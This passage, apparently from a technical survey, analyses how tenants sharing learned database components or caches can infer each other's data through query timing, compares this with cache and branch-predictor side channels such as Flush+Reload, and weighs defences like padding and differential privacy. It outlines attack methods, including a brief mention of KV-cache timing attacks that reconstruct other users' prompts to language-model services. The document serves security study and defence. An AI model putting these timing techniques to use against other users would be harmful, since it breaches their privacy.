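A database server has many settings, such as how much memory each query may use and how many processors can work on it. An automatic tuner adjusts these settings to suit the workload. If the workload is mostly Birch's short lookups, the tuner may give each query less memory so that more can run at once. Alder's large monthly report may then no longer fit in memory and have to use the disk, taking 30 seconds instead of 8.

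A busy server also slows Alder's report, but Alder can tell the two causes apart by running the report at a quiet hour, when the load has gone but the settings remain. Many different workloads lead to the same settings, so Alder might conclude that short queries now dominate, but it would learn almost nothing about any particular query.

Tuning the optimizer's cost formulas could reveal slightly more. Tian mentions recent work that uses machine learning to fit the constants in SQL Server's formulas to a target workload. Those constants help determine when the optimizer switches from one query plan to another. Alder could look for the switching point by varying a range condition, as in the attack on cardinality estimators, and check whether the point moves after each tuning. But the point would also move when the estimates change, and Alder could not easily tell which change had moved it.

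### Learned Bloom filters

A Bloom filter is a compact summary of a set of keys that lets a database skip files that can't contain the key it is looking up. It consists of a row of bits, all initially 0, and several hash functions, each of which turns a key into a seemingly random position in the row. For every stored key, the database sets the bits at that key's positions to 1. When a tenant looks up a key and any of its bits is 0, the key is certainly absent. If all the bits are 1, the key is probably present, but other keys may have set those bits. Such a false positive makes the database read a file unnecessarily, but the lookup still returns the correct answer.

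*Adversary Resilient Learned Bloom Filters* (Almashaqbeh, Bishop and Tirmazi, 2024) explains that a learned Bloom filter puts a classifier in front of a smaller ordinary Bloom filter, called the backup filter. The classifier scores how likely each key is to be in the set, and the learned filter accepts every key whose score reaches a threshold. Some stored keys score too low, so the backup filter checks the keys that the classifier rejects. Together they never miss a stored key, and they can produce fewer false positives than an ordinary filter of the same size. Roblox, the games company, used learned filters in production to cut the cost of some of its join queries by 25%.

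An ordinary filter's hash functions scatter its false positives at random among the absent keys, whereas a classifier's false positives resemble the stored keys. Suppose the table holds customers' phone numbers and many of Birch's customers live in Leeds. The classifier might accept 20% of absent Leeds numbers but only 1% of absent numbers from elsewhere. If Alder looks up 200 absent numbers from each town, it gets about 40 slow lookups for Leeds and about two for any other town. Alder could thus learn where Birch's customers live without guessing any of their numbers.

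These rates are invented, but false positives can visibly increase latency. Almashaqbeh and colleagues report that an attacker who deliberately causes them can make lookups up to eight times slower in RocksDB, a storage engine from Meta that uses ordinary Bloom filters. The classifier could also leak information through its running time, since a key it accepts skips the backup filter. That difference is probably tiny compared with the time it takes to read a file.

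*Prefix Siphoning* (2023) provides the closest experimental evidence. It attacks range filters, which can rule out a whole range of keys at once and contain no learned model. The attacker recovered stored keys and the beginnings of keys by timing queries. Switching off the vulnerable filters would stop the attack but greatly reduce throughput. The result makes a similar attack on learned filters more plausible, although a classifier's errors may be less closely related to the stored keys.

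### Private and robust filters

Almashaqbeh and colleagues prove that their filters are robust, meaning an attacker can't easily force false positives. In their basic test, the attacker chooses the stored set, sends a limited number of queries, and must then name a new key that the filter wrongly accepts. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, the attacker's chance of success is at most negligibly higher than the intended false-positive rate. But the attacker already knows the stored set, so the proof cannot show that the filter hides it.

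One of their designs might still reduce the leak. It divides the stored keys by classifier score, scrambles both groups with secret keys, and puts each group in its own Bloom filter. Even a key with a high score must then pass a Bloom filter to be accepted. But if the two filters have different false-positive rates, the share of slow lookups would still depend on the score. The proofs also cover only sets that never change after the filter is built, which excludes many database tables.

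Work on privacy is newer. Tirmazi (2025) knew of no earlier analysis of privacy in learned Bloom filters, and gave the first constructions with differential privacy in *Adversarially Robust Bloom Filters*. His method changes the set of keys before the provider builds the filter or trains the classifier, so the guarantee covers both. *DPBloomfilter* (2025) offers a similar guarantee for ordinary filters.

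The Warner filter keeps each real key with probability p and adds each possible key that isn't in the set with probability 1 − p. Adding or removing one real key changes the probability of any resulting filter by at most a factor of p/(1 − p). With p = 0.99 the factor is 99, which is weak protection. Even so, if a million real keys come from a billion possible ones, the filter gains about ten million false keys and loses about 10,000 real ones. With p = 0.75 the factor falls to 3, but the filter gains about 250 million false keys and loses a quarter of the real ones. Because it loses real keys, the method is unsuitable for a database that must return every matching row.

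The Mangat filter adds decoy keys but never removes a real one. A slow lookup doesn't prove that a key is stored, because the key may be a decoy, but a rejected key is certainly absent. This protection suits a list of patients, where only presence is sensitive. Tirmazi doesn't count decoys in the false-positive rate, but in a database each lookup of a decoy causes an unnecessary read.

Neither method hides the overall distribution. If Birch's million keys fill half of a range of two million, then with p = 0.99 about half of that range is in the altered set, compared with 1% of the keys elsewhere. A classifier trained on this set can easily learn which range contains Birch's keys. Tirmazi also leaves open whether the private filters are robust and whether any robust learned filter can accept new keys after construction.

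Even with a guarantee that hides a filter's contents, tenants could learn about those contents through their own lookups. *Adversarial Correctness and Privacy for Probabilistic Data Structures* (2022), which defines privacy for ordinary filters, treats this leakage as unavoidable whenever someone is allowed to query the filter. The leakage matters more for a learned filter, because each false positive may also reveal something about similar keys.

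### Who shares a model in practice

Industry remains hesitant to use learned optimizers, according to Tian, partly because they are hard to explain and debug, and partly because they can slow queries when the workload changes. Vendors usually keep their existing optimizer and let it learn small corrections. Those corrections can leak information between customers only if the vendor applies what it learns from one customer's queries to another's.

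| System | What it learns | Whose queries it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| SQL Server cardinality feedback | Which assumptions suit a query | Earlier runs of the same query or expression in one database |
| BigQuery history-based optimization | Which changes to a plan help | Similar queries in one project |
| Azure automatic tuning | Which tuning actions help | One database's, with lessons from all databases on Azure |
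| Redshift run-time prediction | How long a query will take | One cluster's, with a model trained across many customers' clusters |

Microsoft's *Cardinality estimation (CE) feedback* explains that SQL Server's feedback corrects wrong assumptions behind row estimates. For example, the database may assume that two conditions are independent when they are closely related. If the estimate for a join is wrong, SQL Server tries another assumption the next time the query runs and keeps it if it works better. Microsoft's *Cardinality Estimation Feedback in SQL Server 2022* describes these adjustments as specific to each query. A newer version learns about parts of queries and saves the results to disk, so they survive a restart.

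The small scope doesn't protect tenants who share a database. If Birch has run a query several times, Alder's first run of the same query may already benefit from the correction. The leak would resemble the one from LimeQO's stored plans, and nobody seems to have tested for it. According to Microsoft, reading the stored feedback directly requires a special permission, but in the newer version, SQL Server marks the correction in the query plan when it applies feedback learned from part of a query. A tenant allowed to view its own plans could therefore find the correction without timing any queries.

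BigQuery can make larger changes, such as joining tables in a different order. In an example from Google Cloud's *Use history-based optimizations*, a repeated query's processing time falls from 60 seconds to 30 on the second run and 20 on the third. Changes to comments or spacing don't affect what BigQuery has learned about a query. If a user changes a constant, such as a company's name, BigQuery may reuse some of the optimizations, so a match would not always reveal the exact query.

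Freiling and Romanenko (2024), in *Get up to 100x query performance improvement with BigQuery history-based optimizations*, said that the feature learned only within a single Google Cloud project, the unit in which customers organise their work. Yong and Goel (2026), in *Agentic Future Ready With BigQuery*, also describe no learning across customers. Two firms with separate projects should therefore not affect each other through this feature. But if a software company serves Alder and Birch from one project, both firms share that project's history.

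In Google's demonstration, Freiling and Romanenko advise readers to choose a project that has never run the sample query, because otherwise they may see only the optimized version. Alder could apply the same reasoning to a query it suspects Birch has run. BigQuery also lists the optimizations applied to each job in the job's details. If Alder can see the details of its own jobs, and its first run of a query already lists an optimization, someone else in the project has probably run a similar query. This method would not require timing queries, but it is an inference from the documentation and has not been tested.

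Azure's automatic tuning has a wider scope. Microsoft states that it "learns horizontally from all databases on Azure", but also describes its recommendations as based on each database's own workload. Both can be true if the service learns in general which actions tend to help, then applies that knowledge to one database at a time. In that case, other customers might influence whether Alder gets an index, but Alder could hardly trace the decision to Birch because the training data covers so many databases.

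Redshift is the clearest published example of a model trained across customers. Its run-time predictor, which Amazon calls Stage, first looks for a recent run of the same query and then tries a model of the customer's own cluster. If that model's prediction is too uncertain, Stage uses a larger model trained on many customers' clusters. Redshift schedules queries using predicted run times, so other customers' queries could in principle affect how long Alder's query waits. Alder could notice Birch's influence only if Birch's queries alone changed the larger model enough to alter a scheduling decision.

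The risk of such a model depends partly on its inputs. *Pre-Execution Query Slot-Time Prediction in Cloud Data Warehouses* (2026) describes a run-time predictor for BigQuery that extracts its inputs from the full text of past queries and from facts about individual tenants, such as their number of accounts. Unlike Bao's network, a predictor that uses query text could become sensitive to particular names or values, but whether this one does depends on which features it extracts.

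No one seems to have publicly reported a leak between tenants through any of the four commercial systems, but this is weak evidence of safety because no one seems to have published a serious search for one. SQL Server and BigQuery would be fairly easy to test, since a researcher can act as both tenants in a single database or project. Testing how one customer affects Redshift's cross-customer model would probably require Amazon's help.

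### Models trained on customers' query logs

Some providers want to improve a customer's row estimates without reading the customer's data. *Data-Agnostic Cardinality Learning from Imperfect Workloads* (Wu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) presents GRASP, an estimator developed for this purpose at ByteDance. ByteDance's business units can't freely share user profiles or purchase records with one another, and many of its cloud customers don't want to give it access to their data. GRASP therefore trains on past queries, the number of rows each returned, the names of tables and columns, and the size of each table.

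Wu and colleagues argue that query logs "typically raise fewer privacy concerns than direct data access" and that customers share them more readily. They use "privacy" to mean limits on who can see the data, and they state that GRASP does not guarantee differential privacy.

Customers may be more willing to share logs, but the logs don't necessarily reveal less. On a demanding film-database benchmark, GRASP performed comparably to or better than traditional methods built from the data itself, even though its training queries covered only 10% of the possible combinations of tables. It could do this only because the queries and their row counts contain much of the information in the data's distribution. SAM needed only 20,000 queries to rebuild an approximate copy of a census table. The ByteDance businesses that Wu and colleagues studied average more than two million queries per database each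 week, although real queries are repetitive and may cover the data less evenly.

Logs can also contain secrets that the tables don't, such as Birch's interest in a takeover. In one of the ByteDance workloads, queries filter on individual user IDs, so the log records which users' data the business looked up. A customer who shares such a log may expose information about individual people as well as totals.

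GRASP itself exposes this information to the provider but not to other tenants, because it trains on one database's queries at a time and would be retrained each week. The logs could leak information between customers only if a provider combined them to train one model for everyone. A provider might want to do this for new customers, who have few past queries of their own.

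## How the leakage differs from that of processor caches and branch predictors

Tenants of a cloud service often share a processor as well as a database. Since the early 2000s, researchers have used shared processor parts to extract secrets such as encryption keys. These hardware side channels resemble the leaks from learned components in that one party's data or activity leaves a trace in a shared structure, and another party detects it by timing its own work. But the two kinds of attack require different access and reveal different information.

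### Attacks on processor caches

A cache is a small, fast memory that holds copies of the data and program instructions the processor has used recently. It stores them in lines of typically 64 bytes and groups the lines into sets. Each address in main memory belongs to one set, and when that set is full, a new line replaces an old one. The smallest caches each serve a single core, or processing unit, while all cores usually share the largest cache.

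In a Flush+Reload attack, the spy and the victim share some memory, such as a single copy of a program library that both use. The spy repeats three steps:

1. It removes one line of the shared memory from every cache, using an ordinary processor instruction.
2. It waits briefly while the victim runs.
3. It reads the line and times the read. A fast read means that the victim used the line in the meantime and brought it back into the cache.

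In *FLUSH+RELOAD*, Yarom and Falkner measured 44 processor cycles for reads from the fastest cache and usually 270 to 290 for reads from main memory. In a real attack, a memory line that the victim has used comes from the slower shared cache, which adds 22 to 39 cycles, so the gap is about 200 cycles, or 60 to 70 nanoseconds. They attacked an encryption program that ran its multiplication code only for key bits equal to 1. A spy in another virtual machine watched when that code ran and recovered an average of 96.7% of the secret key's bits from a single signature or decryption.

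Prime+Probe needs no shared memory. The spy fills one cache set with its own lines, waits, and then times rereading them. If the victim has used an address that maps to the set, one of the spy's lines is gone and the read takes longer. Many addresses share a set, so the spy learns less precisely what the victim used.

Cloud providers do not merge different tenants' memory, which rules out Flush+Reload between them. *Last-Level Cache Side-Channel Attacks Are Feasible in the Modern Public Cloud* (Zhao, Fletcher and colleagues, 2024) showed that Prime+Probe on the shared cache, which Amazon had dismissed as impractical, works on Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs in short-lived containers. The spy must get onto the victim's machine and then find the right cache sets among 57,344, or among 896 if it knows the target's position within a page of memory. Once the spy was on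 the same machine, the rest of the attack took about 19 seconds and recovered a median of 81% of the bits of a secret number used to make a digital signature.

The trace in a busy cache is brief. Zhao and colleagues found that background activity used each set 11.5 times per millisecond on Cloud Run, versus 0.29 on a quiet machine. Each set held eleven lines, so if new lines always replaced the oldest, an unused line on Cloud Run would last about a millisecond.

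### What a branch predictor stores

A branch is a point where a program goes one of two ways depending on a condition. *Leaking Secrets through Modern Branch Predictor in the Speculative World* (2021) describes the usual predictor, which guesses the direction from a table of small counters. In a common version, each counter runs from 0 to 3. At 2 or 3, the processor predicts that the program will take the branch, and each outcome moves the counter one step up or down. A separate register holds the directions of the most recent branches, so the processor can use different counters for the same branch in different contexts.

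Programs that run on the same core can share these counters. *ANTMAN* (2026), which proposes a way to detect attacks on branch predictors, divides these attacks into training, victim execution and probing. For example, in training, the spy sets a shared counter to 2. The counter then rises to 3 if the victim takes its branch and falls to 1 if it doesn't. To probe the counter, the spy runs its own branch that uses the same counter and doesn't take it. The processor predicts wrongly at 3, losing a few nanoseconds, and correctly at 1, so the timing reveals whether the victim took its branch.

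The spy must run on the victim's physical core. According to Zhao and colleagues, cloud providers generally prevent tenants from using the same core at the same time, which makes such attacks harder than attacks on the shared cache.

### A cache attack on SQLite

Cache attacks can also recover the contents of a database. *Database Reconstruction from Noisy Volumes* (Shahverdi, Shirinov and Dachman-Soled, 2020) describes an attack on SQLite, a widely used database engine. The attacker's program runs on the same machine as the database but cannot query it or see the answers. Other people send range queries, such as a request for all patients admitted between March and June.

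SQLite executes certain lines of its code once for every row it returns. The spy monitors two of these lines with Flush+Reload and counts how often they run, which gives the approximate number of rows in the answer. The spy doesn't know which range each count belongs to.

The counts can still fit together in very few ways. Suppose a table covers three months, with 30, 100 and 80 patients. The six possible ranges return 30, 80, 100, 130, 180 and 210 rows. The spy looks for three counts, including the total of 210, whose differences also appear in the list. The counts 30, 130 and 210 qualify, since their differences are 100, 80 and 180. Read as running totals after each month, they give monthly counts of 30, 100 and 80 patients. The only other solution is 80, 180 and 210, which gives the same months in reverse order. A spy cannot tell which order is right from row counts alone, but might know,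 for instance, which end of the year is busier.

In practice the counts are slightly wrong, usually too low, because the spy misses a row if SQLite runs the line just before the spy removes it from the cache. Shahverdi and colleagues therefore accepted differences that nearly matched. They tested the attack on samples of 100,000 American hospital records, using a laptop and 10,000 random queries on the month of admission. Collecting the timings took about eight hours and processing them another three. The attack recovered the number of patients in each of the twelve months, with errors of at most about 0.11%. With eight other demanding processes running on the laptop, the average error was still below 2%. The method suits columns with up to about 15 different values, because the search for matching counts quickly becomes too slow beyond that.

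The result is a distribution, as in the attack on the learned index, but far more detailed. The spy could count individual rows because it watched the database's code run. Shahverdi and colleagues also considered the total duration of each query, but found it a much noisier measure of the number of rows. A remote tenant can measure only that duration. The attacks on row-level security worked well with query duration because PostgreSQL's policy check added hundreds of microseconds for each hidden row.

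### Buffer pools and plan caches

Databases also have their own caches, which a tenant can reach without running a program on the server. A buffer pool keeps recently read pages of tables and indexes in memory. If Birch has just read a page, Alder can read its own rows on that page without waiting for the disk, which saves perhaps a hundred microseconds on a solid-state drive and several milliseconds on a spinning disk. So Alder could learn that someone recently read rows stored near its own.

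A plan cache keeps the plans of recent queries so that the database can skip planning when the same query runs again. If tenants share the cache, a query that starts unusually quickly has probably run before. LimeQO's store of verified plans is also a plan cache, except that LimeQO improves the plans as well.

Some databases reuse a cached plan for queries that differ only in their constants. Suppose Birch searches for orders from a village, and the database caches a plan suited to a few rows. Alder then searches for orders from a large city, and the database reuses the plan, which is very slow for so many rows. From the delay, Alder can guess that someone recently searched for a place with few orders. In this respect the cache acts like a learned optimizer, because one tenant's query affects how the database runs a different query.

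Language-model services provide evidence that shared software caches leak through ordinary requests. Many store intermediate results computed from the beginnings of recent prompts, so a new prompt that starts with the same words gets a faster response. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reviews attacks that use this difference to test guesses and reconstruct parts of other users' prompts. Caches that match similar requests as well as identical ones also leak, because a request that resembles an earlier one gets a faster response.

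### The differences side by side

The table uses the PGM-index and Bao as its examples of learned components. The entries for software caches and the size of the timing gap for branch predictors are typical values rather than results from one experiment.

| | Processor cache | Branch predictor | Buffer pool or plan cache | Learned index | Learned optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it stores | Recently used memory lines | Outcomes and destinations of recent branches | Recently read pages or recent plans | A fitted summary of all keys | A model fitted to recent plans and their running times |
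| How long a trace lasts | Until eviction, about a millisecond on a busy server | Until other branches overwrite it | Until eviction, from seconds to hours | Until a rebuild on different keys | Until retraining without the query |
| Information about items nobody accessed | Almost none | Almost none | Little | Yes, all stored keys affect it | Some, as one query can change the plans of similar ones |
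| Timing gap | 60–70 nanoseconds | A few nanoseconds | Microseconds to milliseconds, or more with an unsuitable plan | About 50 nanoseconds | Up to many seconds |
| Must the attacker share a machine? | Yes | Yes, and a core | No | No | No |
| Does observing change the state? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, once the probe enters the training window |
| Can the provider clear or divide it? | Yes | Yes, with hardware support | Yes | Dividing works, but a rebuild on the same keys restores the trace | Yes, but the optimizer loses what it learned |

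The timing difference for the learned index is nearly as large as the one for the processor cache, but it is much harder to measure. In Yarom and Falkner's tests, no read from main memory took less than 200 cycles, so a spy on the same machine could tell with one timing whether data came from the cache or from main memory. A tenant can time only a whole database query, which takes thousands of times longer than the index's 50-nanosecond difference, and so may need millions of timings.

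However, a tenant can repeat its lookups more freely than a cache spy can. A spy's own read puts the monitored line back into the cache, so the spy must remove it again and wait for the victim to act. Repeated measurements help only if the victim repeats its activity. Shahverdi and colleagues needed about 120 observations of each range query, each of which required someone else to send the query. Lookups in a PGM-index leave the model unchanged, so Alder can keep timing the same state even if Birch does nothing. Bao falls in between, because Alder's probe becomes part of the training data.

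An attacker also needs much less access to exploit a learned component than a hardware cache. Attacks through hardware caches usually require control of a program on the same hardware. Espiritu and Cash draw the same contrast with their attacks on row-level security, which are remote and need only queries. Many database services don't let customers run their own programs on the database server, and a provider can place sensitive customers on separate machines. Neither measure helps if the customers still query one shared model.

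### Separating the model from the cache

A learned component runs on a processor with caches, so its timings mix both kinds of leakage. Schuster and colleagues separated the two in the PGM-index experiment by rebuilding the indexes between queries, which removed the B-tree's timing difference but not the PGM-index's.

A rebuild disturbs whatever earlier lookups left in the cache but produces the same segments, so a difference that remains after a rebuild must come from the keys. A similar test could help with other components. For example, a researcher could clear the buffer pool before each query to Bao and check whether a past query still has an effect.

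The cache may still play a part, since an index with more segments fits less well in it, even after repeated rebuilds. The delay would then come from the cache, although the information about the keys would come from the model. A provider should know this, even though an attacker needn't, because a larger cache might hide the delay without removing the information from the index.

### Whether caches are learned systems

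Schuster and colleagues argue that caches and branch predictors are early learned systems because they adapt to their inputs. A cache that keeps recently used lines in effect predicts that programs will soon need them again. On this view, hardware side channels are an early example of the problem with learned databases, and more adaptive components will produce more leaks like them.

The argument is strongest for branch predictors. Jiménez's *Perceptrons for Dummies* calls conditional branch prediction a machine learning problem, and some processors solve it with a perceptron, one of the simplest neural networks. Jiménez and Lin introduced the method in 2001 in *Dynamic Branch Prediction with Perceptrons*. Seznec's *Yale80 in 2019* lists Oracle, AMD and Samsung among the companies that use it.

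The perceptron keeps one weight, a small positive or negative number, for each recent branch outcome. It counts an outcome as +1 if the program took that branch and −1 if it did not, multiplies each by its weight, and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the perceptron predicts that the program will take the next branch. If the prediction was wrong or the sum was close to zero, the processor raises the weights of the outcomes that matched the actual result and lowers the others.

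Branch predictors also resemble learned components in that a wrong prediction only causes delay. *Inferring Fine-grained Control Flow Inside SGX Enclaves with Branch Shadowing* (2016) notes that the table of branch destinations only has to supply predictions, unlike a cache, which has to supply correct values. The underlying weakness is similar too. *A Lightweight Isolation Mechanism for Secure Branch Predictors* (2020) traces attacks on predictors to the lack of thorough isolation between processes, and Schuster and colleagues trace leaks from learned components to information that flows through a shared model.

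Learned database models and perceptron branch predictors both generalize, while a simple cache only stores copies. With 20 recent outcomes there are about a million possible histories, and a table would need a separate counter for each one. A perceptron covers them all with about 20 weights, so it can make predictions even for histories that have never occurred. But a perceptron generalizes about how branch outcomes relate to one another, while a learned index summarizes customers' keys.

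How long state persists doesn't cleanly separate learned components from caches either. A processor cache may lose a line within a millisecond, but a page can stay in a quiet database's buffer pool for hours. On a busy server, new queries might replace all 2,000 in Bao's window within minutes.

Another possible difference is that a learned component's state relates to data and queries, whereas a cache holds memory addresses. Shahverdi and colleagues had to study SQLite's code to turn cache hits into row counts. Interpreting latencies from Bao also takes a great deal of work, because a tenant never sees the learned model's parameters and so needs an offline copy of the system to carry out the attack. Debenedetti and colleagues distinguish physical side channels, which exploit how a system carries out its computations, from leaks that the system's design creates and that ordinary queries can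 reveal. Learned components have features of both, since the shared training data creates the leak but the attacker reads it through timing.

The learned index is the strongest argument for a difference in kind. The state of a cache, a branch predictor or Bao depends on what programs have done, so Birch's traces eventually disappear from all three if it stops running queries. The state of an index fitted from scratch depends on the keys Birch has stored, even if nobody has ever looked them up. Rebuilding the index therefore reproduces Birch's trace for as long as its rows remain in the table, whereas clearing a cache removes the trace until Birch runs more queries.

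## Defences and what they cost

Schuster and colleagues claim that leakage is inherent in shared learned components. If they are right, no defence can remove the leak and still keep the full benefit of sharing, so a provider has to decide how much of that benefit to give up.

### Why sharing implies some leakage

Providers share a model among tenants because what it learns from one tenant makes another's queries faster. If what it learns from Birch's data and past queries speeds up one of Alder's queries, the average latency of that query must vary with Birch's data and past queries. Its latency distribution then varies too, which violates noninterference.

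Nothing in this argument depends on machine learning. A buffer pool in which Birch's reads speed up Alder's queries fails the same test.

The argument also sets no lower limit on the size of the leak. Suppose that pooling the queries of 1,000 tenants cuts Alder's average latency from 20 milliseconds to 10. If all tenants contributed equally, removing Birch's queries would add about 10 microseconds to Alder's average latency. The real figure is probably lower, since additional examples usually improve a model less and less. Alder's 10-millisecond gain comes from all the tenants together, but to spy on Birch, Alder would have to detect the effect of Birch's queries alone.

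The argument does not apply to a model trained only on public data, or only on Alder's own, because such a model does not depend on b. The argument also assumes that Alder can observe the gain. If the provider finishes Alder's query early but delays returning the answer, it can hide the gain from Alder and still use the saved processor time to serve more tenants.

### A separate model for each tenant

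If the provider trains a separate model for each tenant, using only that tenant's rows and queries, Birch's data no longer affect the model used for Alder's queries. The two firms still share processors, memory and disks, so information can still leak through those.

Giving each tenant its own learned index takes hardly more space than sharing one, because the indexes are small and Alder's orders do not overlap with Birch's. Separating the optimizers has greater drawbacks. Bao's recommended training window holds 2,000 queries, and if 50 equally busy tenants each have their own window, each window takes 50 times as long to fill as a shared one. By then, many of the recorded running times may be out of date. A new tenant starts with no records. The total amount of training need not rise, since each model would retrain after every 100 queries from its own tenant.

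A provider could give new tenants a better start by training a common model on public benchmarks and then adjusting a copy for each tenant. This avoids leaking customers' information only if the provider's engineers do not choose the benchmarks by studying customers' logs.

Keeping tenants' data separate takes much more storage when tenants may read some of the same data. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) examine this problem in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*. They study vector databases, which represent texts or images as lists of numbers and find the ones most similar to a query. A single index for everyone stores each item once, but searches also cover items the user may not read. A user who may read a quarter of the items needs about four times as many candidates to find the same number of permitted results. If each role has its own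 index, every search covers only permitted items, but the database must store a copy of each item for every role that may read it.

In a small example with three roles, the separate indexes hold 1.5 times as many items as a single index. Han and colleagues look for layouts between these two. They group items into blocks, where every item in a block can be read by exactly the same roles, then copy or merge blocks within a storage budget. In the example, copying two blocks raises storage to 1.2 times the original. On three datasets, their method answered queries 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as one earlier partitioning method and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as another.

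The method is designed for speed and complete results, but merging blocks could leave a timing leak. Searching a merged block takes more work when it holds a larger share of items the user isn't allowed to read. A tenant knows how many items it can read, so it might estimate the number of hidden ones from the search time. A provider worried about this leak would have to rule out merging and pay for the extra storage.

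### Constant response times

If every query took equally long, latency would reveal nothing. Dar and colleagues came close to this for lookups of unique keys in a table with row-level security. To do this for all queries, the provider would have to hold back every answer until the slowest possible query would have finished. In the earlier example of Birch's takeover plans, Alder would then wait at least 20 seconds even when Bao chose the 6-second plan, so tenants would not notice any speedup from Bao.

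Wei, Harris and colleagues, in *Tail Victims in Termination Timing Channel Defenses beyond Cryptographic Kernels*, describe the overhead of this worst-case padding as tremendous for general programs. They add that researchers have evaluated it only on short or cryptographic programs, under restrictions that rule out waiting for a disk. A variant with less overhead stops any query that exceeds a time limit. In a system for differentially private queries, its overhead could still reach 2.5 to 6 times, and the answers became less accurate. Stopping queries early would not suit a tenant who needs every matching row.

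### Predictive padding

A provider can limit how much information response times carry instead of making them all equal. Askarov, Zhang and Myers (2010), in *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels*, showed how to achieve any chosen limit with some loss of performance. In the usual version, the provider predicts how long a query will take and holds the answer until then. If the query is still running then, the provider doubles the prediction.

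If the first predicted response time is 1 millisecond and each later prediction doubles, the database can return an answer only after 1, 2, 4, 8 milliseconds and so on. There are 17 such times up to about 65 seconds, so the timing of one response can leak at most log₂ 17, or about 4.1 bits. For queries that take longer than a millisecond, this defence at most roughly doubles the response time.

Four bits per response soon add up. To limit the total, the provider can keep the longer prediction for all of Alder's later answers instead of going back to 1 millisecond. Suppose Alder always has a query waiting. Over T milliseconds, the prediction can double only about log₂ T times before it exceeds T. Each doubling happens at one of at most T moments, so its timing carries at most log₂ T bits. The total is therefore at most about

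(log₂ T)² bits

A day has 86.4 million milliseconds, which gives about 700 bits of leakage however many queries Alder sends. But a single slow report delays every answer Alder receives afterwards.

The limit applies to the amount of information, not its importance. Seven hundred bits could hold only about 23 social security numbers, but one bit is enough to reveal whether Birch ran a particular query. If each query starts from a prediction of 1 millisecond, Bao's 6-second plan returns its answer after 8.2 seconds and the 20-second plan after 32.8 seconds, so Alder can tell them apart as easily as before.

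Padding works better against small differences. If the server holds the answer to an ordinary 377-microsecond lookup until 1 millisecond has passed, it hides the learned index's gap of 49 nanoseconds. Alder could get around this by requesting more keys until its query takes almost exactly 1 millisecond. Each answer would then leave after 1 or 2 milliseconds, and the gap would slightly change how often it left late. If the server's running times follow a bell curve, an attacker who learns only whether each one exceeded 1 millisecond needs about 1.6 times as many timings as one who sees the exact times. This attack fails if the provider keeps the longer prediction, because all answers after the first late one would leave on the slower schedule.

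Wei and colleagues found the same weakness near the boundaries in real programs. In one test, they ran three queries from a standard business benchmark on PostgreSQL, each with 120 possible secret inputs such as shipping dates. Without a defence, an attacker who timed the queries picked the right input 90.3% of the time. Predictive padding reduced the average accuracy to below 10% across all the programs they tested, which also included a web browser and graph-analysis software. But for about 2.5% of the secret inputs, the attacker's best three guesses still included the right one more than 90% of the time. Inputs whose running times were close to a boundary could become easier to identify than they were without padding.

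The database attacker in that test measured the victim's queries by watching network traffic, whereas Alder can time only its own queries. The results still apply to padding in general, and they show that a provider should check how well each secret is protected rather than rely on the average.

Random delays are less reliable. Wei and colleagues chose delays that reduced an attacker's three-guess accuracy on a graph program from 56.5% to 17%, but accuracy on the browser was still 41.5% with the same delays. An attacker can also average out the delays, since doubling the noise only quadruples the number of timings needed.

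### Why guaranteed speed is not enough

A shared component with a proven maximum lookup time can still leak information through variations in timing below that maximum. For example, a guarantee that no PGM-index lookup will take more than 300 nanoseconds would still allow the difference between 142 and 191 nanoseconds that the timing experiment found.

Worst-case padding can be practical, however, when there is a limit on how slow an operation can be. At ε = 8, a PGM-index with up to a billion keys has two to four levels and needs about four comparisons on each. If the database always did the work of four levels, it would make about 16 comparisons per lookup, and the amount of work would no longer reveal the index's height. Lookup times might still vary with how much of the index fits in the processor's cache. Query optimizers have no comparable limit, and the slowest plan for a query can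 take hours.

### Differential privacy for past queries

A provider can also limit how much any one contribution changes the model. A randomised training method M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one unit, and any set O of possible results,

Pr[M(D) in O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in O] + δ

Here ε is a privacy setting, unrelated to the PGM-index's error limit, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The protected unit can be one row, one query or everything belonging to one tenant.

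Suppose the unit is one query, and Alder wants to know whether Birch's query is in Bao's training window. Alder's timings add further randomness, but they cannot weaken the guarantee as long as they depend on Birch's query only through the model. Let O be the set of outcomes after which Alder answers "yes". The probability on the left is then Alder's true-positive rate (TPR), and the one on the right is its false-positive rate (FPR), so

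TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ

With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an attack with a false-positive rate of 1% has a true-positive rate of at most 2.7%. If Birch ran ten of Alder's 1,000 candidate queries, Alder would flag about ten that Birch never ran and, on average, at most 0.27 of the ten it did run. The more revealing queries in the Bao simulation had a true-positive rate of about 24% and a false-positive rate of about 1.3%, which, with δ = 0, is possible only if ε is at least 2.9.

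The protection is weaker when Alder already has a strong suspicion. If there is a 50% chance that the query ran, an attacker facing ε = 1 could still be right up to 73% of the time. The same arithmetic limits private Bloom filters, which *Differentially Private Set Representations* (Patel, Persiano and colleagues, 2025) proves must be wrong at least 27% of the time at ε = 1.

The guarantee also weakens as a tenant contributes more queries. If Birch has 20 queries in the window, it protects their presence as a group only at 20ε. Retraining weakens the guarantee too, because each new network gives Alder another chance to learn about the same query, and in the worst case the values of ε add up. At Bao's recommended settings, a query stays in the window for 20 successive networks. The table shows the effect on an apparently strict setting of ε = 0.1 per query and network.

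| What Alder is trying to detect | Networks trained on it | Total ε | Highest true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 1 | 0.1 | 1.1% |
| One query | 20 | 2 | 7.4% |
| A group of 20 queries | 1 | 2 | 7.4% |
| A group of 20 queries | 20 | 40 | No limit |

More careful accounting can lower the total privacy loss calculated for repeated training, but a provider that wants to hide all of a tenant's activity should make the tenant the unit of protection. That limits how much tenants can gain from one another. With δ = 0, the definition implies that Birch's data can reduce Alder's average latency by at most a factor of e^ε, or 9.5% at ε = 0.1. If Alder and Birch are the only tenants, they have little reason to share a model. With 1,000 tenants, the limit on their joint contribution is loose enough for the model to be very useful, even though no single tenant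 affects it much. Differential privacy therefore suits components that many small tenants share.

### Running time and heavy users

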